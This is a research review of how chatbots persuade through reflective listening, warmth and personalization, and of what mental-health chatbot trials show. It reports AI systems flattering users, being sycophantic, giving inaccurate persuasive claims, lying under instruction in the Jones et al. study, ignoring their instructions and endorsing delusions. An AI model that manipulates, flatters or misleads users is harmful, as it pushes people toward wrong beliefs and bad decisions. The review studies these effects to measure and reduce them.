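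The most likely reason is that asking about the participant's views for two or three turns, in conversations that averaged seven, leaves the model fewer turns to make its own case. Prompts that led the model to make more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so part of this difference may come from something else that varied with the claims, such as how knowledgeable the model sounded.

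Listening may also matter less here than in door-to-door canvassing, because these participants had already agreed to talk. Human canvassers can tell true stories from their own lives, while a language model would have to make them up.

The claims that persuaded people were often wrong. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. GPT-4o probably made more errors because it packed in so many claims.

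*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

### Chatbots that ask and reflect but don't argue

Deep canvassing still ends in arguments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested a chatbot that was closer to a motivational interviewer. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on whether schools should limit the teaching of controversial topics. In both, GPT-4 tried to move participants away from their own opinions, using one of four methods:

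- **Generic message.** Participants read a single persuasive message.
- **Tailored message.** Participants read a message that GPT-4 had adapted to their background and views.
- **Direct argument.** GPT-4 argued its case over a six-turn conversation.
- **Motivational interview.** GPT-4 asked questions and offered reflections for six turns, so that participants would convince themselves. Its instructions told it not to introduce new arguments.

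A control group read about board games or discussed them. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive method, although the researchers had predicted it would be the most persuasive. Effective methods generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The interview had a significant effect on opinions about schools but not on opinions about immigration. A chatbot can therefore shift opinions a little just by choosing what to ask about and reflect, but a single written message seems to do at least as well.

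Motivational interviewing may not suit this task, because Miller designed it for undecided people. Someone who wants less immigration may have few reasons of her own for wanting more, and the chatbot was not allowed to supply any.

A chatbot's influence may also be harder to spot when it interviews users than when it argues, because users can tell which side an argument favors. When the researchers mapped the wording of GPT-4's messages, the interviews looked much the same whether the chatbot was steering people left or right.

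A chatbot can also question a belief without steering the user toward a different one. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, based their chatbot on street epistemology, in which one person asks how another came to a belief and how reliable that method is, without debating the belief itself. Participants believed a conspiracy theory but not completely, rating their agreement 6 to 9 out of 10. The chatbot asked for their reasons and then discussed their reservations. Two other groups reflected without a chatbot, one on their reasons and the other on their reservations.

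Belief weakened in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, so the chatbot had no detectable effect beyond what people could do by themselves. Belief also weakened in a fourth group, whose members considered their doubts about ordinary ideas, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism. The method seems to lower confidence in general, which helps when a belief is false but does harm when it is true.

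Reflection may not have caused all of this drop. Meyer and colleagues compared people's ratings before and after, and people chosen for a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one when asked again. But the results count against the idea, which Festinger's and Bem's theories might suggest, that spelling out the reasons for a belief always strengthens it. Reflection had no significant effect on people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, or on those who cared most about whether the belief was accurate.

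### Praise, emojis and expert advice

A change of opinion on a rating scale doesn't always lead to a different decision. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured both. They told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money in case the project went wrong, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, participants answered both questions again.

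The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but its manner varied. The warm version opened with praise, such as "Great question", and added emojis. The contextualized version explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A third version combined warmth with these analogies, and a plain version used neither.

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or contextualization alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale. The version with both did not differ significantly from the plain one.

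Participants' decisions hardly depended on the assistant's manner. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, and the differences between assistants were too small to detect. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. All the groups talked to an assistant, so the study can't show how many people would have switched without one when asked a second time. A yes-or-no decision also misses smaller changes, since a person can lose several points of confidence in the experts and still follow their advice.

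Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis made the warm assistant seem less competent, or that praise made people suspect it was trying to win them over. Neither warmth nor contextualization significantly changed trust. People who trusted the assistant's competence were more persuaded, while those who trusted it emotionally were less persuaded. Participants rated their trust only after deciding, so they may have adjusted it to fit the decision.

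This experiment tested surface warmth, such as "Great question," which an assistant can say to anyone. Reflective listening is quite different because it makes a claim about a particular person that can be right or wrong, such as "You're worried that the barrier money will come out of the library budget." The participants also had little for an assistant to reflect, since they were given a list of questions to ask about a fictional city and most had no reason to feel strongly about its budget. Yazan and colleagues recommend that future studies test warmth as empathy and responsiveness instead.

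### Matching a user's style or using her values

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, came closer to separating an assistant's manner from its use of what people tell it. They asked 240 participants to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, using real data from unnamed companies. No ranking was obviously best. Participants then discussed the stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, and ranked them again.

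The AI matched its communication style to the personality of half the participants. Separately, it framed its arguments around the values and circumstances of half the participants. The evidence and the recommended ranking stayed the same.

Participants noticed when the AI matched their style and when it framed arguments around their values, but only the values framing reliably changed their rankings. It raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% and about doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking. Each combination of features had only 60 participants, so a small effect of style could have gone undetected.

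The study by Rahman and colleagues is probably the clearest warning about how a reflection could lead someone to follow bad advice. They assigned the AI's ranking without regard to the participant, so the AI could evidently make an arbitrary ranking sound suited to a person's values. The study didn't test reflections themselves, but if an assistant says, "You're close to retirement and you don't want surprises," and then recommends a stock as a good fit for someone like that, the user may accept the recommendation because the description of her is accurate. An assistant that honestly starts from the user's priorities should give better advice, but the user can't tell from the accuracy of the description whether the advice follows from it.

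Yazan and colleagues' contextualized assistant also used what participants had said about themselves, but it was less persuasive than the plain one. The results may differ because a person's attitude to risk is relevant to which stock they should buy, while an analogy from their hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget. Personalization also added only 0.43 points to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. People may be easier to influence when they have no settled opinion and the choice depends on their values.

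Participants said they felt more influenced when the AI used their values, but their ratings of its correctness, trustworthiness and likeability were not detectably higher. A company that surveyed users only about their trust in its assistant would therefore have missed the effect. Participants whose first rankings were furthest from the AI's moved the most toward it, even though they judged its advice less correct, so people can doubt advice and still move toward it. Disagreement may not have made these participants more persuadable, since they also had more room to move.

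### When the assistant keeps being wrong

Users might learn to ignore an assistant's manner if they can tell when its answers are bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they can. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a canoe and drops it into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser and could change each one. The adviser was a language model in most of the experiments.

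In the third experiment, with 420 students, the model argued for either the correct answer on all of the first four questions or the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer. To make persuasion especially difficult, the researchers chose the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some students learned the correct answer after each question, while others received no feedback. The table shows how many of those who had a conversation with the model gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

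| Feedback after each question | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed the model that had always been wrong somewhat more often than the one that had always been right, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351). The result suggests that four wrong answers in a row did little to discourage students from following the model. The second experiment, which also gave no feedback, ended with a question that students were unsure about. They adopted the model's answer 90% of the time if it had been right before and 89% if it had been wrong.

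Feedback protected students from the unreliable model but not from the reliable one's mistake. Two-thirds of them abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of because the reliable model, which had been right every time before, argued against it.

Students resisted some of the bad advice. Without feedback, when the model disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet resisting bad advice did not make them more skeptical of the model on the fifth question. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

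People's ratings of the model were also a poor guide to whether they followed it. In the first experiment, students who received feedback rated the reliability of the model that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7, but still adopted its answer to the last question 61% of the time.

These models had instructions to lie if necessary and to build rapport so that users would trust them. An ordinary assistant usually makes mistakes without meaning to, and its user may have more to lose than a student solving puzzles. Each experiment also lasted only one session, so the results don't show what people learn over months of use.

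### Why flattery went with success

In the third experiment, students gave up their correct answer 42% of the time after talking with the model, compared with 17% when it only displayed an answer with no explanation. A conversation adds arguments, rapport and answers to questions all at once. To see which parts of the conversation mattered, Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 14 features of 3,563 conversations from all four experiments.

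Of the model's strategies, flattery (complimenting a person's intelligence or reasoning) was the most strongly associated with success, with an odds ratio of 1.55. If the model persuaded 70% of people without flattery, this would correspond to about 78% with it.

Another label, closer to what counselors do, covers replies that validate a person's point before correcting it, such as "I get why you'd think that, but...". These replies were associated with failure (odds ratio 0.39), but the association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the other features.

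Neither result shows that the phrases themselves helped or hurt, because the researchers didn't randomly assign them to conversations and the model's wording depended partly on what people wrote. Flattery could be associated with persuasion even if it had no effect. Suppose the model persuades 90% of the 50 people who are open to its answer and half of the 50 who are stubborn, whether or not it compliments them. Open-minded people write friendlier messages, so the model compliments 20 of them but only 10 of the stubborn ones. It will have persuaded 23 of the 30 people it complimented (77%) and 47 of the 70 it didn't (67%), an odds ratio of about 1.6.

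The same problem could make validation look harmful. The model used "I get why you'd think that" more often with people who had disagreed with it from the start, and any phrase used mainly with people who are hard to persuade will seem unpersuasive. It also used such phrases more often when its own answer was false, so they aren't a reliable sign that the assistant has weighed the user's view fairly.

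Jones and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the model flattered people only after they had come to agree with it. They looked only at its first message, and adjusted for the length of the person's opening message and whether it contained disagreement or probing questions. The association became stronger, with an odds ratio of 2.49. This makes a real effect more plausible, but opening messages can also differ in ways these adjustments don't capture, such as how tentative or friendly the tone is. The researchers say establishing a cause would require assigning flattery at random.

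A model also doesn't need flattery to persuade people. The fourth experiment used GPT-5, which flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions in the earlier experiments. When GPT-5 disagreed with people on their first question, before it had any record of being right, it persuaded 83% of them.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Yazan and colleagues could change an assistant's tone while keeping its arguments the same. Developers usually shape tone through training, which can change the answers too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) that models trained to reply more warmly made more errors and became more sycophantic. *Nature* published a later version in 2026 with a more cautious title, in which such training "can" reduce accuracy.

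The researchers separated sycophancy from ordinary mistakes by asking questions with and without a statement of the user's belief. Their analysis accounted for differences between model families and question sets. Warmth training increased errors more when the user had stated a belief, and this interaction multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.25, beyond the separate effects of warmth training and stated beliefs. A developer who tested a warm model only on neutral questions would therefore underestimate how often it gives wrong answers to users who state a belief.

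One plausible reason is that people who write kindly also tend to avoid contradicting others. A model that learns from kind replies could pick up both habits, even if the developer wanted only the first. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth in general, not for accurate paraphrasing, so their results don't show that a model has to become less accurate to listen well. In Moore and colleagues' tests on delusional conversations, GPT-5.4 summarized what users said more often than GPT-4o and endorsed far fewer delusions.

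When warmth training does reduce accuracy, users can be worse off even if they trust the assistant no more than before. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and users follow 60% of its advice, good or bad. They will follow bad advice 12 times in 100. If warmth training lowers accuracy to 75% and users still follow 60% of the advice, that rises to 15. If the warmer tone also leads them to follow 65%, it rises to about 16. Most of the increase in this example comes from the loss of accuracy, and that part would occur even if a warm manner had no effect on reliance, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

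## What trials of mental-health chatbots show

Most trials of mental-health chatbots test whether users get better. To learn what reflective listening contributes, researchers need to compare chatbots that do the same job with and without reflections. The closest attempts at this comparison come from research on smoking.

### A smoking chatbot with and without reflections

*A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested four versions of MIBot, a chatbot meant to move undecided smokers toward quitting. All four asked essentially the same five questions, starting with what the smoker liked most about smoking and ending with the steps needed to change the habit. The first version answered each reply with "Thank you". The second used GPT-2, an early language model, to reflect what the smoker had just written, and asked "Did that make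 sense?" The third had a better reflection generator, and the fourth also asked follow-up questions.

Smokers rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that they could quit, before talking with the chatbot and again a week later. They also rated the chatbot's empathy on the CARE scale, which patients use to rate doctors and nurses.

| Version | Smokers | Average rise in confidence | Gained confidence | Tried to quit in the next week | Empathy (0–50) |
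|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 52 | 1.0 | 60% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Early reflections | 98 | 1.2 | 53% | 34% | 33.1 |
| Better reflections | 99 | 1.3 | 51% | 25% | 35.3 |
| Better reflections, longer conversation | 100 | 1.3 | 61% | 38% | 36.2 |

The clearest comparison is between the first and third versions, because the fourth also made the conversation longer. The better reflections raised perceived empathy by 3.8 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. They raised confidence by only 0.3 points more than the questions alone did, and the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.0 for that difference. The reflections clearly made the chatbot seem more empathic, but it is uncertain whether they helped people feel more able to quit.

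Brown and colleagues concluded that asking the questions produced most of the effect. They saw some sign of a further benefit in the fourth version, the only one that produced a statistically significant rise in smokers' readiness to quit. But readiness rose by 0.4 points in both that version and the questions-only version. The rise in the questions-only version probably missed significance because that version had half as many participants.

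Even the full-point gain with questions alone may not be an effect of the chatbot. The researchers mostly selected people with low confidence, whose ratings would tend to rise somewhat anyway when they answered again. The smokers were also paid and knew that the researchers wanted to improve the chatbot. Each version had its own group of smokers, recruited at a different time and not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed from the start.

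The reflections also varied in quality. GPT-2 sometimes reversed a smoker's meaning, describing someone who wanted to quit as wanting to keep smoking. When one participant said that going cold turkey was the best approach, the chatbot replied, "A smoker can't really do that." A filter in the later versions removed some of these mistakes, but good reflections might still have had a larger effect than the average.

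Newer models write better reflections. In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write reflections that linked a smoker's latest answer to an earlier one. For example, a smoker who had complained of bad breath and now wanted to cut down might read that smoking less could help with the bad breath. Raters accepted 132 of 150 such reflections. However, GPT-4 wrote them for 50 old transcripts, so the smokers could not say whether the reflections were right.

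Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, dropped the script and had GPT-4o conduct the whole conversation. Among 106 smokers, confidence was 1.7 points higher a week later, but there was no control group. These smokers also started with less confidence than those in the questions-only group (2.8 compared with 3.6), which left more room for a rise. The chatbot scored 42 for empathy, compared with an average of 46 for nurses in another study, and an automated coder classed 98% of what it wrote as consistent with motivational interviewing. Ali and colleagues plan a randomized trial against a simpler digital program, but that would test the whole conversation rather than the reflections alone.

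### Randomized tests of counseling style

*New Doc on the Block*, a 2025 review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, found 15 studies. Three were randomized, and all of those compared whole styles of counseling.

The first trial, *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022), assigned 153 students who smoked to one of two scripted chatbots. One reflected their answers, affirmed them, asked open questions and asked permission before giving information. The other was neutral and used phrases such as "Got it, let's move on". The students rated the two about equally for empathy (3.46 and 3.35 out of 5). Their motivation to quit rose by a similar amount with either chatbot, from 6.1 to 6.7 overall on a scale from 0 to 10.

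This was a weak test of reflection because the neutral chatbot sometimes used simple reflections, repeating what the student had said, as in "you smoke within 5 min after waking up". The trial therefore came closer to comparing a chatbot that had many counseling skills with one that had a single skill. The students barely noticed the difference, rating the first chatbot 3.72 out of 5 for resembling motivational interviewing and the neutral one 3.50.

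The same researchers then tested a stronger contrast. In *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, He, Basar and colleagues (2024) compared a motivational interviewing chatbot with a confrontational one that challenged smokers' excuses and gave unrequested information about the risks. The 229 smokers, again recruited through a university, rated the motivational chatbot higher for empathy (3.59 compared with 2.94). In the main analysis, the two groups of smokers differed mostly in their experience of the chatbot and hardly at all in their intention to quit or their confidence that they could resist smoking.

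Motivational interviewing did better in an exploratory analysis. Between the end of the first session and the end of the second, intention to quit rose by 0.55 points with the motivational chatbot and 0.22 with the confrontational one. This could mean that reflective listening helps or that confrontation puts people off. In interviews, users of the motivational chatbot more often valued being made to think about their habits, while users of the confrontational one more often valued the facts it gave them.

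### What a waiting list can't show

Trials that measure symptoms provide even less evidence about reflection. In one of the earliest, in 2017, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave 70 students either Woebot or an e-book about depression. Woebot was a scripted chatbot based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Over two weeks, the students who used Woebot became less depressed, while those given the e-book did not.

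Therabot, from Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI therapy chatbot tested in a randomized trial. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half were given Therabot, and the rest joined a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the average improvement among users as 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns. These percentages overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list also improved. Its advantage over the waiting list was between about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is still large for a phone app.

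Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tests whether getting the treatment is better than waiting for it. Therabot's users received prompts to write about how they felt, CBT techniques, replies at any hour and the hope that comes with starting treatment. They presumably received reflections and validation too. The people on the waiting list got none of this, and having to wait may have made them feel worse.

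Suppose users improve by 6 points and people on the waiting list by 3. The extra 3 points could all come from the exercises, or the exercises could add 4 points while validation that kept people dwelling on their troubles took away 1. The trial would have the same result either way.

Some comparison groups rule out more explanations for an app's benefits. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026), McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes the app they tested, gave their control group a standard CBT workbook. This controls for the benefit of reading about therapy, but unlike the workbook, the app was interactive and personal, so the comparison can't isolate any effect of feeling understood.

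*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared 185 adults who used a therapy chatbot, used ordinary ChatGPT, or only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbots reduced depression more than questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot was no better than ChatGPT on any outcome, and the difference for depression was 0.03 standard deviations, though the trial was small enough to have missed a modest difference. If the two are equally effective, the therapy chatbot's special design added little, and people were helped by something both chatbots offered. That could be reflection and validation, which ChatGPT uses freely with people in distress, but it could also be advice or the chance to put a problem into words.

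*GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared a chatbot that taught skills from dialectical behavior therapy with two controls, a web page and a general chatbot. It had only 45 students across the three groups, too few for more than a pilot. The wording of messages became more positive with the specialized chatbot than with the general one, but positive wording is a poor measure of how people are doing.

A larger trial used a more demanding comparison. University students in distress used a chatbot for 12 weeks, attended in-person group therapy or joined a waiting list. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used the chatbot were less anxious at the end than those in group therapy. That is impressive, but a private conversation at any hour differs in many ways from a weekly meeting with strangers.

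Combining trials doesn't solve the problem, because most of them tested whole programs. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression across ten studies with 1,301 participants. For anxiety, the benefit was a negligible 0.03 across eight studies with 1,161 participants. Results also vary with the people treated. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) describes a study in which the chatbot didn't help women around the time of childbirth.

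Researchers could test the effect of reflection on its own. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, randomly varied both who wrote the feedback that 263 patients received and who the patients thought had written it. It would be no harder to vary whether the same feedback opens with a reflection.

### A reflection agent checked against its instructions

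Trials also seldom examine what the chatbot wrote. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2027; released in September 2026 ahead of a conference), Nepal, Soh and colleagues point out that Therabot's researchers monitored its conversations for safety but did not analyze them systematically. Nepal and colleagues analyzed the conversations from a different trial, which was about careers, not mental health.

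In that trial, young adults spent four days thinking about their career plans. Half discussed them with an agent built on GPT-4o, and the other half answered nearly the same questions on a form. Those who used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who used the form. To find out why, the researchers labeled all 17,930 messages and compared the agent's behavior with its written instructions. They ran the trial twice with different instructions, first with students and then with a national sample.

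| Instruction | Which run | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
| End each activity in a set way | Both | Complied in 97–98% of sessions |
| Ask one question at a time | First | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of turns |
| Collect at least 15 responses | First | Complied in 7% of sessions |
| Do not automatically validate everything | Second | Praised, approved or reassured in 52% of turns |
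| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |

The agent followed only rules that were easy to check, such as the limit on length. But it often broke the one-question rule, which is just as easy to check. Zhang and colleagues' interviewing bot had the same fault. So a model may not follow an instruction even when a program can check it, though a developer can at least detect the failure.

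The 52% includes brief openers such as "Great"; without them, it is about a third. The praise looks automatic because it depended so little on what the participant said. It followed about half of messages whether the person was exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and rose to 67% only when someone had committed to a plan.

The agent challenged people in about 1% of turns in both runs, although it was instructed to do so only in the second. More than half of the participants in the second run were never challenged. Human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, so the exact rate is uncertain, but challenges would be rare under any definition.

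This praise had no detectable link to how people fared, even though it appeared in 24% of the agent's turns with one participant and 73% with another. Pressing people to decide was the only behavior that had such a link. Participants who were asked more often to choose a goal or a step ended with more doubt about their plans. Nepal and colleagues are cautious about this result because it was the only reliable association in 32 tests and indecisive people would attract more requests anyway. When someone declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again, and the commitments it then obtained were the weakest.

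The agent restated or interpreted what people had said in 84% of its turns. Almost everyone received many reflections, so counting them can't show whether they had an effect. Comparing the agent with the form that other participants wrote to, which never replied, can't show this either, because the two differed in too many other ways. Still, the trial is a useful counterexample to the fear that reflection and praise make people surer of themselves. After the agent had approvingly repeated their plans for four days, people were slightly less committed to those plans than people who had used the form.

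### The working alliance

Therapists call a good working relationship with a client the working alliance. It consists of agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and a bond between therapist and client. According to He and colleagues, a stronger alliance predicts better results in addiction treatment provided by people.

Researchers usually measure alliance with a 12-item questionnaire, adapted for chatbots by replacing the therapist's name with the chatbot's. He et al. called their chatbot Roby. An item about goals reads "Roby and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals", and an item about the bond reads "I feel that Roby appreciates me". Only the first could be literally true of a scripted program. A single alliance score can therefore combine a correct judgment that the chatbot is helping with a mistaken belief that it cares. In the 2022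 trial, alliance rose slightly between the two sessions because scores on the goal and task items rose, while bond scores didn't change.

A strong alliance with a chatbot is arguably useful, and the chatbot can deserve it. A program that sets quitting tasks does help with what a smoker who wants to quit is trying to do. CBT also depends on practice, so someone who feels comfortable with the program is more likely to do the exercises and benefit from them. ReachMD reports that in the 12-week student trial, students who felt a stronger alliance used the chatbot more and improved more as a result. But students who were already getting better may have felt warmer toward the chatbot, so the trial doesn't establish which caused which. Users can still reasonably trust a program to be patient, keep to the task and suggest sensible exercises if it does those things, whether or not it is reliable on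 pharmacology.

The worry is that users may also trust the chatbot this way on medical and factual questions. A woman who has spent a month talking to a chatbot about her anxiety may ask it in the same chat whether she can stop taking her antidepressant.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users felt they could trust and communicate with Therabot to about the same degree as a mental health professional. It doesn't specify what they trusted the chatbot to do. Someone might trust it to keep a secret but still check what it said about a drug.

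In the 2022 smoking trial, students gave Roby 4.2 out of 5 for communicating correctly and for being competent and believable, although it sometimes misunderstood them and gave wrong replies. Students who rated it higher on this also tended to report a stronger alliance with it, with a correlation of 0.57 after the second session. Feeling well treated may have led them to overlook mistakes, but it's just as possible that students who met fewer mistakes gave better marks for everything. Kadambi and colleagues' results weigh against spillover, since feeling closer to their chatbot did not go with significantly more trust.

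The researchers in these trials asked users about their symptoms, motivation and relationship with the chatbot. None of the trials directly tested whether users with a stronger alliance were more likely to believe a false medical or factual claim from the chatbot.

### Where a clinician would challenge

A chatbot can score well on empathy and alliance but fail when therapy requires disagreeing with the user. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested chatbots against standards drawn from guidelines for therapists, including the standard that a therapist should not go along with a delusion. In one test, the user claimed to be dead and wondered why everyone was acting normally. A commercial therapy chatbot replied that the user seemed to be having difficult feelings after passing away.

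That reply is a textbook reflection because it tentatively names a feeling and ties it to what the person said. It also accepts the person's claim to have died. A therapist could have named the fear or confusion without mentioning the death. Human therapists answered the test messages appropriately 93% of the time, compared with less than 80% for the language models.

Those models are now old, and the gap has narrowed for some of their successors but not all. In the later DelusionEval tests, GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed delusions, while Grok 4.20 usually did. Delusions are easier to handle in one respect, because a developer can tell a model never to agree that a user is dead. Ordinary therapy requires finer judgment. For example, a patient who says everyone at work despises her may need sympathy first, and then a question about what her colleagues have actually done.

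Chatbots seem to be better at empathy than at tailoring therapy to the patient. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot's sessions on the scale used for human therapists. The chatbot did very well on empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. A patient might leave such a session feeling understood but with her beliefs about, say, her colleagues unchanged. According to Dartmouth, Therabot's own researchers warn that generative chatbots can become dangerous in a crisis if no clinician is overseeing them.

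Asking a model to challenge people more may not be enough, because the career agent thoroughly ignored that instruction. Nepal and colleagues suggest using a second model only to produce one counterpoint per session, and counting how many reach the user. They haven't tested this, and the counterpoints would need to be good. Smokers who talked to the confrontational version of Roby received many challenges, and they were less engaged by the end of the second session than after the first.

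## How to measure confidence that an assistant has not earned

The trials of mental-health chatbots didn't test whether feeling understood makes people believe a chatbot's false claims. An assistant that restates a problem well may also be more likely to solve it, so a fair test has to subtract the confidence that a good restatement justifies.

### What a good paraphrase is worth

Suppose a user thinks an assistant has a 60% chance of answering her question correctly, and it then paraphrases the question well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence she should now have:

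new odds = old odds × (share of right advisers who paraphrase well ÷ share of wrong advisers who paraphrase well)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that her adviser is about to give the right answer, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If 80% of advisers who are about to give the right answer paraphrase well, and 40% of the others do, then a good paraphrase is twice as likely from a right adviser. Hearing one should double her odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the figures are 98% and 95%, the ratio is about 1.03, and her confidence should rise to only about 61%.

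Today's assistants are probably closer to the second case, since models that were asked for empathy paraphrased in nearly every reply. A person who hasn't been listening often paraphrases badly, but a language model can fluently restate a question about a drug without knowing anything about the drug. Someone who learned from human advisers that a good paraphrase is a good sign may therefore trust an assistant too much when it paraphrases well.

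A bad paraphrase should change a user's confidence more than a good one. In the second case, 2% of right advisers and 5% of wrong ones paraphrase badly, so a user who sees her question garbled should lower her confidence from 60% to 37.5%. Over many replies, the common small rises and the rare large falls cancel out, so the average confidence of a user who reasons correctly stays at 60%. If reflective wording raises users' average confidence without making the answers better, users must be giving the wording too much weight.

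Researchers could estimate the two percentages by having an assistant paraphrase and then answer several thousand questions with known answers, while raters judge each paraphrase without seeing the assistant's answer. The results would vary by subject. In a complicated dispute over a will, an adviser often goes wrong by misreading the situation, so a good paraphrase is decent evidence that the advice is right. If the question is whether two drugs interact, the adviser is unlikely to misread it, so a good paraphrase is only weak evidence that the adviser knows the answer.

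### Defining the gain

The unwarranted confidence gain is the change in users' stated confidence minus the change in accuracy:

gain = (confidence with reflection − confidence without) − (accuracy with reflection − accuracy without)

Confidence is the average probability that users give to the assistant's answer being right, and accuracy is how often it is right. The gain in unearned confidence is the rise in confidence minus any rise in accuracy. Suppose users give plain replies a 62% chance of being right and reflective ones 70%, on average, and both kinds are right 65% of the time. The gain is 8 points. If telling the model to paraphrase also made it read more carefully, and the accuracy of its reflective replies rose to 70%, the gain would be only 3 points.

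The simplest method is to compare two replies that give the same advice and differ only in a reflective opening sentence. The advice is equally accurate in both, so any rise in confidence counts as unwarranted. "Unwarranted" is slightly harsh, because participants don't know that a researcher added the sentence at random, and they may be reasoning sensibly from experience. A rise still shows that the wording misled them in this setting.

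An increase in confidence can also bring users closer to an assistant's actual accuracy. If an assistant is right 80% of the time but users think it is right only 60% of the time, a friendly opening that raises their estimate to 70% halves their error. Researchers should therefore report the initial gap between users' confidence and the assistant's accuracy, as well as the change in confidence. But these users became better calibrated by luck, and the same opening might add the same 10 points to users' confidence in an assistant that is right half the time.

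Researchers also have to say which belief they are measuring. "How likely is it that the assistant's answer is right?" measures trust in the advice, while "How likely is it that your manager wants you out?" measures belief about the matter itself. The two questions may be equivalent when the assistant agrees with the user, so an experiment also needs cases in which the assistant disagrees to separate them.

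### How far people move toward a number

When the answer is a number, researchers can see how much the advice counted without asking about confidence. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a homeowner guesses that a new roof will cost $10,000, an assistant says $14,000, and she settles on $13,000, she has moved $3,000 across a $4,000 gap, so the weight she gave the advice is 3,000 ÷ 4,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. In the model used in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a weight *w* implies that she considers the advice *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times as precise as her own estimate, so a weight of 0.75 implies three times as precise. If a one-sentence reflective opening raised the average weight from 0.5 to 0.75 while the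 figures stayed the same, users would go from treating the assistant as equally precise to treating it as three times as precise as themselves.

The ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first guess. If the assistant had said $10,100 and the homeowner had settled on $10,500, the weight would be 5. Researchers can avoid this by choosing questions where the advice will be far from most people's guesses, or by fitting one equation to all the answers instead of averaging separate ratios.

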